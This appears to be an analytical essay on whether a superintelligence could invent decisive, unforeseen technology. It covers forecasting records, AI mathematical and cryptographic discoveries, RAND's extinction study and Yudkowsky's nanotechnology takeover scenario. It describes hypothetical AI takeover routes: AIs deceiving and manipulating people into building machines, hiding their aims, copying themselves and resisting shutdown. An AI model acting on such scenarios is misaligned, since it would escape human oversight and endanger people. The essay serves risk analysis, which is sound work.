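In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight technical experts to rate each one on a five-point scale, and found that fewer than half had come true in time. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than about 50 per cent in every other field, including defence. The worst forecasts included cheap, reasonably effective missile defence and human hibernation lasting months or years.

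Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, estimates that about 45 per cent of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts succeeded and argues that they probably expected 90 to 95 per cent to. So a sceptic can fairly say that serious people often predict impressive technologies that never arrive. If half of the specific predictions on a list like theirs fail, an author's confidence is not enough reason to be nearly certain of a vaguer prediction about some decisive weapon.

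Expertise may help less than expected. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Specialists in a field did no better than other people. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more reliable than predictions of change, so a forecast that no decisive technology will appear shouldn't be trusted more because it sounds cautious. The finding about specialists probably applies better to broad predictions than to predictions of mechanisms, since only a nuclear physicist could have written the Frisch-Peierls memorandum.

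The scores also depend heavily on how a study defines success. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues in which only 14 per cent of forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded. That study counted a forecast as successful only if its date was off by no more than 30 per cent of the time it looked ahead. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010 would fail if the technology arrived in 2017. Such a forecast would still be useful in assessing the argument about superintelligence, because it would have named the technology.

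Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed studies of past long-range forecasts and concluded that it is hard to learn much from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 but didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so a reader can't tell a confident error from a reasonable gamble. Their accuracy usually can't be compared with that of a simple rival method, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. These problems weaken the case for trusting forecasters about as much as they weaken the case for dismissing them.

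### Jumps ahead of the trend

AI Impacts looked for inventions that suddenly outran past progress. Its researchers took a measure such as the height of the tallest building, extended the earlier trend, and calculated how many years of ordinary progress a new invention had skipped. Grace reports that ten events across 37 trends clearly jumped more than a century ahead. They include an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile.

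Nuclear weapons were an enormous jump in explosive power. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, doubling about once every 500 years. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That was a further 11 doublings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and puts the figure at about 7,000 years.

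The jump disappears if we measure explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, while early atomic bombs cost about $16,800 per ton of equivalent explosive power, even excluding development. The bomb's advantage was that one aircraft could carry it.

A large jump also isn't always decisive. Another of the ten was the Paris Gun, which Germany used in the First World War to shell Paris from 75 miles away. It fired shells about 25 miles high, when the previous record was about one mile, but the shells were small and the gun could only hit targets the size of a city. Nuclear weapons did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage either. By the end of its 1946 tests, it had built only nine and had four left, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949.

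About a third of the trends contained at least one jump of a century or more. Grace treats this as an upper limit on how common such jumps are, because the researchers had picked trends where they expected to find them. Jumps were rare within each trend, at about 1.4 per cent of new data points. This gives some support to premise 2, since technology does sometimes jump far beyond what past progress would suggest. But the study measured the size of jumps, not whether people foresaw them. The missile was a predictable jump, and Wells had described a version of the largest jump three decades before it happened.

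### The inventions missing from the score sheet

The forecasting studies measure how many of the technologies that forecasters named later arrived. Premise 4 needs evidence of how many of the technologies that arrived had been named, which the studies don't measure. Kott and Perconti's average score of 0.76 is equivalent to about 62 correct predictions out of 81. If 100 important military technologies appeared by 2020, these forecasters predicted about 62 per cent of them. If 500 appeared, they predicted about 12 per cent, but the score would be the same. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation and say that failing to predict a technology is as serious as predicting one that never comes.

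Working backwards from known inventions can make people's foresight look better than it was. Someone who already knows about the atomic bomb can search old novels for it and will probably find something. Readers in 1914 didn't know which inventions to look for, and *The World Set Free* appeared among many stories about machines that nobody ever built. A correct prediction is of little practical use if people can't tell it from the wrong ones, and even Szilard read the novel as fiction in 1932.

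A lack of public discussion about a technology is also weak evidence that nobody has foreseen it, especially if it is a weapon, because governments and companies have good reasons to hide their best ideas. Someone searching British patents in 1938 would not have found Szilard's patent on the nuclear chain reaction, because it was secret.

Every inventor in this record was human. Frisch and Peierls worried about Germany because physicists there had read the same papers and could follow the same reasoning. A superintelligence might reach ideas that no human rival was close to, so people would probably foresee its inventions less well than they have foreseen one another's, which favours premise 4. The bomb's history gives less support to the idea that there would be no warning. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* notes that less than seven years passed between the discovery of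 fission and the first nuclear explosion. A faster mind could have shortened the years of confusion before 1940, but it would still have needed tens of kilograms of nuclear material and somewhere to make it.

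## What AI systems have found that people did not expect

AI systems now make discoveries of their own, which give some idea of how well people can foresee what a nonhuman inventor will find. A discovery supports premise 1 more strongly if experts did not expect it. If experts could not tell that it worked even after seeing it, it would also be a case of strong uncontainability. But a discovery made without physical experiments provides little evidence about premise 3, which concerns building things in the world.

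### Move 37

In 2016, move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, baffled commentators. AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, estimated the chance of a person choosing that move at about 1 in 10,000. Professionals came to admire the move as the game went on. A later version, AlphaGo Master, impressed the champion Ke Jie so much that he said "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" (quoted by Nielsen).

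Nielsen imagines a superintelligence constantly producing moves like this in many fields. But such a move was unusually easy to find in Go. The rules describe the game completely, so AlphaGo could play millions of games against itself on a computer and learn which moves led to wins. Nobody has a simulator of a living cell or a war that is nearly as accurate.

### Six months of mathematics

Mathematics does not require laboratories either, and in 2026 AI systems overtook mathematicians at solving open problems. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. Most experts had believed that arrangements based on square grids came close to the maximum, but OpenAI reported that its model had found an infinite family of arrangements with more such pairs.

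The computer scientist Bill Gasarch suggested at the time that such results might stay rare, since this one was a counterexample and relied on mathematics people already knew. On 1 September he said he would write about AI and mathematics again once a system solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. He agreed with a colleague that this might take a while. A week later OpenAI announced that it had solved one, on the Navier-Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. Gasarch (2026) admits in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* that his suggestion "did not age well".

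On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 more open problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude models. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. djbinder considers this unprecedented in science and thinks the closest parallel is the shock to professional Go players after AlphaGo.

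*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release (21 per cent) were counterexamples. Some sceptics had thought that AI would mainly find counterexamples, because a computer can sometimes discover them by trying many cases.

For mathematics, premise 1 no longer depends on evidence from chess. It is less clear how far this applies to inventing technology, which depends partly on what surprised the experts.

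### What surprised the experts

Many mathematicians were surprised mainly by how soon AI systems answered known questions. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects their first responses to the October release. Xiaolei Wu found almost all the major problems of group theory in the section on that field, and had expected this about a year later. This kind of surprise has little to do with technologies nobody can foresee, because people had already written the questions down, often decades earlier. The nearest equivalent in weapons research would be an AI system building something engineers had already named but could not get to work.

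The answers themselves were sometimes not very surprising. Linear programming is a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. The constraints enclose a many-sided shape, and the standard procedure, the simplex method, moves along its edges from corner to corner. According to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a fairly short route always exists between any two corners, even when the shape has a huge number of dimensions. OpenAI disproved it in November. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that experts had been divided and most would not have bet either way. The mathematician Gil Kalai had led public group projects on this problem in 2010 and on a problem about overlapping sets in 2015. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* that OpenAI solved both problems on the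 same day.

The answer to the invariant subspace problem contradicted some experts' stated views. An operator here is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. In a space with finitely many dimensions and complex coordinates, every operator has at least one line whose points stay on that line. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every well-behaved operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space used in quantum mechanics, must also have some smaller part of the space whose points stay within it. In 2013 two specialists announced a proof that it must, but someone found a gap within days, and they withdrew the paper. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had helped to settle the question for a broader class of spaces, published another argument for the same answer. In December 2026 a five-page Anthropic paper, which names Claude as its author, proved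 that at least one such operator has no such part.

The proof builds its operator step by step from operators on larger and larger finite spaces. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that Claude drew on a construction from OpenAI's October solution of an easier problem. OpenAI had kept the blocks of its operator separate, but Claude linked copies of the same block through small disturbances. Claude completed the proof nine days after reading OpenAI's construction.

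Some of the deepest surprises were in the methods AI systems used. One old problem is to find how many colours are needed to paint an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018 an amateur used a network of 1,581 points to prove that four were not enough. OpenAI's system later raised the minimum from five to six. It took an existing idea about colourings whose regions have a well-defined area, loosened the definition, and showed that no five-colouring could exist even under the looser definition. Gasarch had assumed that the system had searched for a bigger network. *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) calls this a clear case of finding a new approach after searching had reached its limits.

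Gasarch was surprised again by a result on matrix multiplication, the task of multiplying two square tables of numbers. For tables with n rows, the school method takes about n³ steps. By August 2026 the best known exponent was 2.37117, and in October OpenAI lowered it to 2.25. Gasarch expected either a further improvement or a long period without one, after which he would begin to suspect that 2.25 was the true limit. Within weeks, OpenAI proved that it was. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), he says it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove this.

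In several of these cases, the system combined known ideas in a way that specialists had missed. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians quoted in Proofs and Prompts, recognised his own favourite trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". This fits the second of the four grades of unforeseeable technology, a new combination of known effects. Such results make it more plausible that people have overlooked useful combinations elsewhere, but results in mathematics don't show whether any combination of devices would defeat an army.

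### Limits that fell and limits that rose

Computer scientists had long treated one of the overturned beliefs, the exponential-time hypothesis of 1999, as a probable law. It concerns how long a computer needs to check whether any assignment of n yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. A computer can try all 2ⁿ assignments, and cleverer methods reduce the exponent to a fraction of n. The hypothesis said that when each condition has three variables, no method can reduce that fraction below some fixed c greater than zero, so the time is always at least 2^(cn). Researchers used this one assumption to derive many other claims about what computers cannot do.

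OpenAI disproved it in October, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes. The time its method takes is roughly

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

where C is a constant. The fraction multiplying n now shrinks towards zero as n grows, which the hypothesis had forbidden. It shrinks very slowly. With natural logarithms and C set to 1 for illustration, the fraction is about 0.7 for a million variables and still about 0.36 for 10^100 variables, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

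The case shows that some limits cited in this debate are less certain than others. The limit on an air conditioner's efficiency comes from physical laws tested for well over a century, while the exponential-time hypothesis was a guess that had survived because nobody could refute it. Someone who argues that a superintelligence could not do something should say which kind of limit they mean. This is particularly important for encryption, most of which relies on problems that nobody has proved to be hard.

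AI systems have also shown that some limits are real. OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication rules out any better exponent, and OpenAI and Anthropic both proved that no efficient procedure exists for a large class of algebraic calculations. A more capable mind will sometimes discover that there is no way around an obstacle.

So far the discoveries have also changed very little outside mathematics. According to Huiberts, the smallest shape in the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and working versions of the simplex method already use tricks that avoid the problem. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects practical uses to follow once people understand the new ideas, as has often happened in mathematics. That is reasonable, but it means even a huge lead in theory can take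 time to become a lead in technology.

### How people checked the answers

The easiest result to check was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, which Alpöge found with an Anthropic model in July 2026. The conjecture said that if a certain quantity calculated from a map built from polynomials is constant and not zero, another polynomial map can always undo the first. A sceptic can multiply out the formulas, confirm that the quantity is constant, and find two different inputs that give the same output. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that the counterexample was short enough for a social media post.

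At the other extreme, a paper from August showed that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which roughly means that mathematicians can describe it consistently with complex numbers. The paper was nearly 100 pages long, and the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid complained to Quanta Magazine that it was badly written. Henry Wilton, who works on several of the problems in OpenAI's October release, expected the proofs to take months to check and digest.

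Software has shortened part of this work. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones, so readers don't have to trust the author. Huiberts believed the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture without reading it because it came with a Lean proof. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the one in the paper. Go Check Yourself (2026) did this for Claude's operator in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample*. The audit unpacked every definition, found that the formal statement matched the original problem, and ran the proof through three separate checking programs, all of which accepted it.

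People soon explained the results. Two researchers posted simpler disproofs of the exponential-time hypothesis, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea wrote a step-by-step guide to Claude's operator within days. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of its October proofs and repaired 14, so people or automated checks could also find errors in them.

None of these results is strongly uncontainable. An expert can see that the proof works with only patience and logical rules they already accept, without learning any new facts about the world. But this is true of every correct proof, so mathematics could hardly have produced a strongly uncontainable result, and the lack of one is not much evidence that there would be none in engineering or biology. The record is also selective, because companies gave their systems questions that humans had posed and published answers that humans or programs could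 check. A discovery that no expert could recognise would probably not be on the list.

### When failure is cheap

Discovery also becomes much easier when answers are easy to check. OpenAI's system attempted about 4,000 problems and produced 372 results. About 63 per cent of those results were full solutions, which is roughly 6 per cent of the problems it tried. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If every attempt at some class of problems had an independent 6 per cent chance of success, a system would need about 40 attempts to have a better than 90 per cent chance of solving at least one. In mathematics, those attempts would cost at most about $40,000 at this price, and the failures would do no harm.

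Each of forty attempts at a new weapon could take weeks and use materials that somebody has to supply, and a failed test might alert the people the weapon was meant to defeat. A success rate that looks superhuman in mathematics could therefore be too low for a secret project. A superintelligence would presumably succeed more often than today's systems, but the mathematical record does not show how much more often.

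### Breaking codes

Among the fields where AI systems have made discoveries, cryptography comes closest to weapons research, because a broken code can be useful to an attacker as soon as it is broken. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic announced two new attacks found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher. AES scrambles data in at least ten rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the safety margin. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

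The model worked for about 60 hours at an estimated cost of $100,000. The programmer Simon Willison notes that people mostly intervened to encourage it to keep going and to ask for something worth publishing (Willison (2026)). People have produced such surprises too. In 2022 two mathematicians broke another scheme meant to resist quantum computers, with an attack that took about an hour on an ordinary computer. Still, few human teams could produce two advances of this kind in less than three days.

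These results are better evidence about premise 3 than any theorem is. An attack on a cipher is software, so it needs no factory, and an attacker can test it privately on a copy of the cipher. If a superintelligence found a decisive attack of this kind, the usual objections about laboratories and materials would hardly apply. It is unclear whether any attack on computers would be decisive. Victims could disconnect machines or switch to a different cipher, but replacing a cipher worldwide would take years, and an attacker who kept the discovery secret could use it for some time before anyone began replacing the cipher.

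### When only an experiment can settle it

Even the Navier-Stokes result, which has the most physical subject, is a theorem about equations rather than about water. In fields where answers must come from experiment or observation, AI systems have done best when people had already collected the data. Nielsen points out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and similar systems overtook the best human scientists simply by training on public data. AlphaFold's data came from decades of laboratory work on tens of thousands of proteins. A superintelligence would have the results of every published experiment, and it might find a great deal in them that people have missed. But it would have no such data for a device unlike anything people have tested.

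Nielsen quotes a claim that AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind system, produces chip layouts as good as or better than human ones in hours rather than weeks or months. Making the chip still takes months. If the layout took six weeks and manufacture took 12, cutting the layout to an afternoon would shorten the whole project from 18 weeks to about 12.

A much older experiment came closer to producing a device that experts could not recognise from its description. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a program that imitates natural selection to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip. The program tried arrangements of the chip's cells, measured how well each distinguished a high tone from a low one, and made new arrangements by mixing and altering the best. The final circuit could distinguish the tones using fewer than 40 of the 100 available cells. Some of those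 cells had no wired connection to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson disabled them.

An engineer who saw only the wiring diagram would have had no reason to expect those cells to matter. This makes the circuit a small example of strong uncontainability as defined, though anyone could confirm that it worked by playing it the two tones. The program also found the circuit without using any knowledge of the effect. It tested thousands of candidates on the chip itself, and each test took a moment and cost almost nothing. The circuit worked less well on a different part of the same chip. A superintelligence that had to search this way would make slower progress on anything that took longer to test.

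## The demand for a concrete pathway

Experiments take time, materials and people, and other people can look for all of these. This is one reason sceptics ask for a concrete pathway, meaning a stated sequence of checkable steps from an AI's starting position to a decisive strategic advantage. Journalists ask for one too. After researchers at Anthropic warned that AI might destroy humanity, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) listed the usual answers, all of them dangers people can already name. They include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and AI systems that copy themselves and resist shutdown.

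People who ask "how, exactly?" may want different things. Some doubt that any decisive technology is physically possible, and a sound design would satisfy them. Others accept that one is possible but doubt that an AI could build it before anyone stopped it. They need to know how many experiments the work would take, where the materials would come from and who would handle them. A third group wants a probability and the model that produces it. A design that shows the technology is possible may not show that an AI could build it in time, and even a believable timetable doesn't give a probability.

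In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort and illustrate ways in which AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. This addresses only the doubt about whether such outcomes are possible. They present the scenarios as possibilities that people can work to avoid, and hope that publishing them will build support for prevention, a purpose that doesn't require knowing the odds.

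Nobody has met the demand for a probability. According to Axios, there is no scientific way to work out the odds. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put them at 10 to 20 per cent, but he calls such numbers a wild guess. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that a trustworthy probability has to come from a record of similar cases or a well-tested theory, and that neither exists for human extinction by AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish an AI's capability from its power to change the world, and they think people can limit its power even as its capability grows. If they are right, a pathway has to explain how the AI gets its power as well as what it invents.

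### RAND's attempt to rule out extinction

Sceptics carried out one of the most systematic searches for a pathway. In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study by Michael Vermeer and his colleagues Lathrop and Moon. Vermeer describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. The team tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

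They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They also set a strict standard, under which the collapse of civilisation did not count if some people survived. They examined three threats: nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet.

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear weapons. They were more worried about disease, although a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. They thought a combination of pathogens could come closer to killing everyone, but an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They did not think ordinary climate change could cause extinction, but some industrial gases trap far more heat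 than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would make the Earth uninhabitable.

The RAND team's conclusions, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), are more mixed than the article's general message that extinction would be very hard to cause. The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They could not tell whether engineered disease was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. They called the heating scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but said it was unclear what AI would contribute to it. They added that an attacker might combine methods, so that one killed the people another had missed.

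So a team that set out expecting to find no pathway came close to finding one that needed only known chemistry. Their doubts were mostly about whether an AI could carry it out. They thought the AI would have to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without human maintainers. The last condition is hard to meet with present technology, because an AI that killed the people who run power stations and repair computers would soon stop working.

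The study offers evidence about whether known means would be enough, but hardly any about unspecified technology. Although its hypothesis covers any tool an AI might have, the team tested it against three threats that people have known about for decades. In his article, Vermeer mentions nanotechnology only when describing what the most confident believers expect.

### Control needs less than extinction

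The Existential Risk Observatory's rebuttal, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), objects that the RAND team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. It also argues that the team was wrong to use human extinction as the test, since people who seize power rarely do it by killing all their subjects. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 per cent of the country's nine million inhabitants.

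The Rotterdam figure makes conquest look too easy. Germany had already invaded the country, and the Dutch had good reason to expect it to bomb other cities. They surrendered in response to all of that force, and an AI would need comparable force behind its threats.

To gain a decisive strategic advantage, an AI would have to overcome organised opposition, but it could ignore a few thousand people on remote islands. Much of the difficulty the RAND team found was in killing the last survivors. One participant in the discussion of the rebuttal added that an AI in secure control could take as long as it liked over anything else it wanted to do. The RAND study is therefore weak evidence against a takeover, even one that used only known weapons.

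The rebuttal suggests that an AI could steal money and hire people, or manipulate public opinion until nobody resisted, but it does not supply a concrete pathway. It acknowledges that calculation could do little to prove or disprove such a scenario. A reader complained that the rebuttal "could have done with a concrete example", arguing that a rogue AI would still have a limited set of tools.

### Yudkowsky's example

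Yudkowsky has repeatedly given an example based on molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building machines and materials by putting each atom or molecule in a chosen place. The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea in the 1980s and early 1990s.

Yudkowsky (2008) set out the scenario in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. An AI learns to predict how proteins fold, orders some custom-made ones and persuades an unsuspecting person to mix them. The proteins assemble into a crude machine, which builds better machines. He imagined this taking about a week, which would feel like more than 19,000 years to a mind running a million times faster than ours. The AI's immediate aim is what he calls rapid infrastructure, a way to act on the physical world at roughly the speed of its own thought. He expected the AI to try another route if one were blocked.

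In *AGI ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky ends the story with the machines copying themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air, spreading around the world and killing everyone at the same moment. He calls this his "lower-bound model", meaning that it is an example of the least a superintelligence could do rather than a forecast of what it would do.

The molecular machines would also solve the maintenance problem that troubled the RAND team, because an AI that could grow its own power plants and computers would no longer depend on electricians. These machines, or something equally powerful, are therefore necessary for a scenario in which all people die suddenly with no visible preparation, but not for a slow takeover in which people keep running the power stations for years.

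Yudkowsky recalls that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out the shape a protein folds into. He has heard this less often since AlphaFold became able to predict those shapes. The example shows that sceptics can pick the wrong obstacle, but predicting the shapes of natural proteins is much easier than designing new ones that assemble themselves into a factory.

### Two carbon atoms and a diamond surface

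titotal (2023), the computational physicist and blogger who played Stockfish with odds, examines how far research on machines of this kind has got in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*. The post traces work on diamondoid mechanosynthesis, which means using tiny tools to build diamond-like structures a few atoms at a time. A tool would push each piece into position, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules bump into one another at random until they react.

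The Nanofactory Collaboration proposed a machine, possibly small enough to fit on a desk, that would turn simple fuels such as natural gas or propane into precise diamond-like products. It would also need electricity and cooling. The group planned to place atoms mechanically, assemble complex structures, do this in many places at once, and then build a factory that could copy itself. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have factories on sale by 2030.

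The first stage was harder than it sounds. In one study, researchers simulated a tool carrying a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface. Friction can't hold something that small, so the tool has to form a chemical bond with it. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each one, gluing the brick to the wall and then tearing your hand away. The carbon pair bonded readily to the surface but tended to come away with the tool when it pulled back. A tool with a germanium tip failed to leave the atoms behind in four simulations out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which surprised titotal. Two tools that touched could also fuse and become useless.

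Only one team in the project did experiments. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had openly criticized Drexler's proposals, agreed to try. He told titotal that after ten months his team had only a few poor images of the diamond surface. Without good images, nobody could have checked whether an atom had landed in the right place. The team switched to silicon and managed to operate a molecular-scale switch by mechanical force. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing any carbon atoms on diamond.

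A microscope's tip loses its sharp end when it touches diamond, and the researchers have to move it to a metal sample to repair it and then move it back. This problem stopped Moriarty, and better simulation would not have revealed it. titotal uses such details to argue that each stage of a project like this has obstacles that theorists don't foresee. titotal guessed that, at the pace of research in 2023, self-copying factories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all.

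Kokotajlo, who wrote about the conquistadors, replied that titotal should have asked what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. He was about 95 per cent sure that some material would allow a self-copying factory far more impressive than living things, and put the chance of such a factory being built at 50 per cent. He gave only a 5 per cent chance to one made of diamond-like material. titotal was more than 95 per cent sure that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria was possible, but was unsure how much more impressive it could be. titotal also doubted that even a million superintelligences could build Drexler's kind of machine within a few years. The two largely agreed about what was possible but disagreed about how long it would take. Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up his 50 per cent figure, and said that as far as he could tell titotal had done the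 same.

### Showing that a machine is possible

Drexler distinguished forecasting what people will build, and when, from exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physical laws would allow with tools that nobody has yet. People often confuse the two in this debate. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, did exploratory engineering for space travel when he published calculations in 1903 showing that liquid-fuelled rockets could leave the Earth. No one could build such a rocket at the time, and the first satellite did not reach orbit until 1957.

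An exploratory engineer can't test a design, so it has to be easy to analyse and has to work even if some of the numbers are wrong. If a part must withstand a certain force, and estimates of its strength could be too high by a factor of three, the engineer designs it to be ten times stronger than it needs to be. The result will probably be clumsy and inefficient, and later engineers will do better. But if the analysis is sound, it shows that physics allows machines at least this good.

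It gives no lower bound on what anyone could build by a given date. As titotal reports, Drexler suggested in 1995 that molecular nanotechnology might arrive around 2015, and Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that it would come no later than 2010. Both were wrong. These mistakes are a reason to be wary of either man's estimates of how long the work would take, but they do not refute Drexler's designs, which were not forecasts.

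Yudkowsky's example combines an analysis of what is physically possible with a forecast. He cites the analysis of what nanotechnology could physically do, which may support his claim that the machines are possible, although the trouble with sticking tools shows that even this analysis can miss things. He then forecasts that an AI would get from an email to a working factory in about a week. Nobody has observed such an AI, and a design on paper can't show how long it would take. The example is a fairly good answer to someone who doubts that the machines are possible. If someone doubts that an AI could build them in time, however, Yudkowsky is mostly asserting what they are asking him to show.

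### What a failed example costs the argument

Defenders often reply to critics of diamond machines that the argument does not depend on this technology. Kokotajlo told titotal that if nanotechnology took superintelligences ten years or more, they would probably have better ways of taking over. On this view, refuting the example rules out only one route to takeover.

How much confidence a defender should lose depends on how much the example was contributing. Suppose someone gives molecular machines a 30 per cent chance of providing a decisive advantage in time and gives all other unspecified technologies together a 40 per cent chance, and treats the two as independent. The chance that at least one would work is

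1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58

If molecular machines then prove hopeless, the figure falls to 0.40. If the person had given them only a 5 per cent chance, it would fall from 0.43 to 0.40. A defender can honestly say that their case doesn't depend on nanotechnology only if it never raised their confidence much.

The reason the example fails also matters. The difficulty of photographing diamond is specific to diamond, so it should hardly affect anyone's opinion of machines made from protein or DNA, where researchers have had successes. But if the example fails because new devices need years of experiments, most of the alternatives could fail for the same reason, and the 40 per cent should fall too.

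Yudkowsky says he uses nanotechnology because people have analysed it in detail. If so, less-studied technologies presumably have difficulties that nobody has found yet. But the practical research was largely the work of one team, which worked on diamond for less than a year with far less money than the collaboration had wanted. That research's failure is only weak evidence about what a superintelligence with good laboratories could do.

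A refuted example also can't remain a lower bound. "A superintelligence could do at least this" is a definite claim as long as "this" is achievable. If it isn't, the defender is claiming only that a superintelligence could do something, and is again relying on an unspecified technology.

### How far thinking can replace experiments

The disagreement about time is really about premise 3, and Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence would need surprisingly little data. He made the case in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, which describes a world where the average IQ is 140 and scientists as able as Einstein are common. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one each second. After about six weeks, people have received about four million bits, which seem to form a picture. A second picture arrives ten years later, and others follow. From these few frames, researchers work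 out the geometry and much of the physics of another universe.

They come to believe that their universe is a simulation run by aliens who are slow and not very bright. They learn to manipulate the aliens, gain access to the aliens' internet and trick one of them into mixing vials whose contents grow into tiny machines. The takeover lasts three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the people inside the simulation.

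Yudkowsky concludes that human scientists extract only a tiny part of the information in what they see. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of Einstein's theory of gravity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. Mathematically, a small amount of data can eliminate a great many possibilities. Each bit can be expected to rule out at most half of those remaining, so 20 well-chosen bits could pick out one possibility from about a million.

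But a machine that thinks of a hypothesis still has to learn whether it is true. Over a fall of one metre, the predictions of Newton and Einstein differ by roughly a billionth of a metre at most, far too little for a webcam to record. The machine might think of both theories and have no way to choose between them. Yudkowsky accepts that a bit reveals nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation. One critic of the story similarly argued that no team of geniuses could deduce how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back, even given a billion years.

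The people in the story also have half a billion years to think. At a speed-up of 10,000, the least that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, a mind would get about 82 years of thought in three days. That is longer than a scientist's career, but one career is often not enough to finish a new technology.

A superintelligence could read every published experiment, but without new ones it would have to calculate how a wholly new device would behave. Quantum mechanics provides the equations for the device's atoms, but as titotal explains, nobody can solve them exactly for large structures. Researchers use approximations instead, and a good simulation can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. They usually test whether an approximation works for a new kind of structure by comparing it with an experiment. A superintelligence might find better approximations and ways to check them against old data, but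 nobody knows how much better they could be.

Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to overengineer its devices so that they work despite remaining uncertainty, and to use its first experiments to build faster tools and laboratories. Overengineering could greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a design depends on 20 unknown facts, each with two possible answers, which gives about a million combinations. If the AI can find a design that works whichever way 15 of the facts turn out, only the 32 combinations of the other five remain, and a laboratory could test a version for each at the same time.

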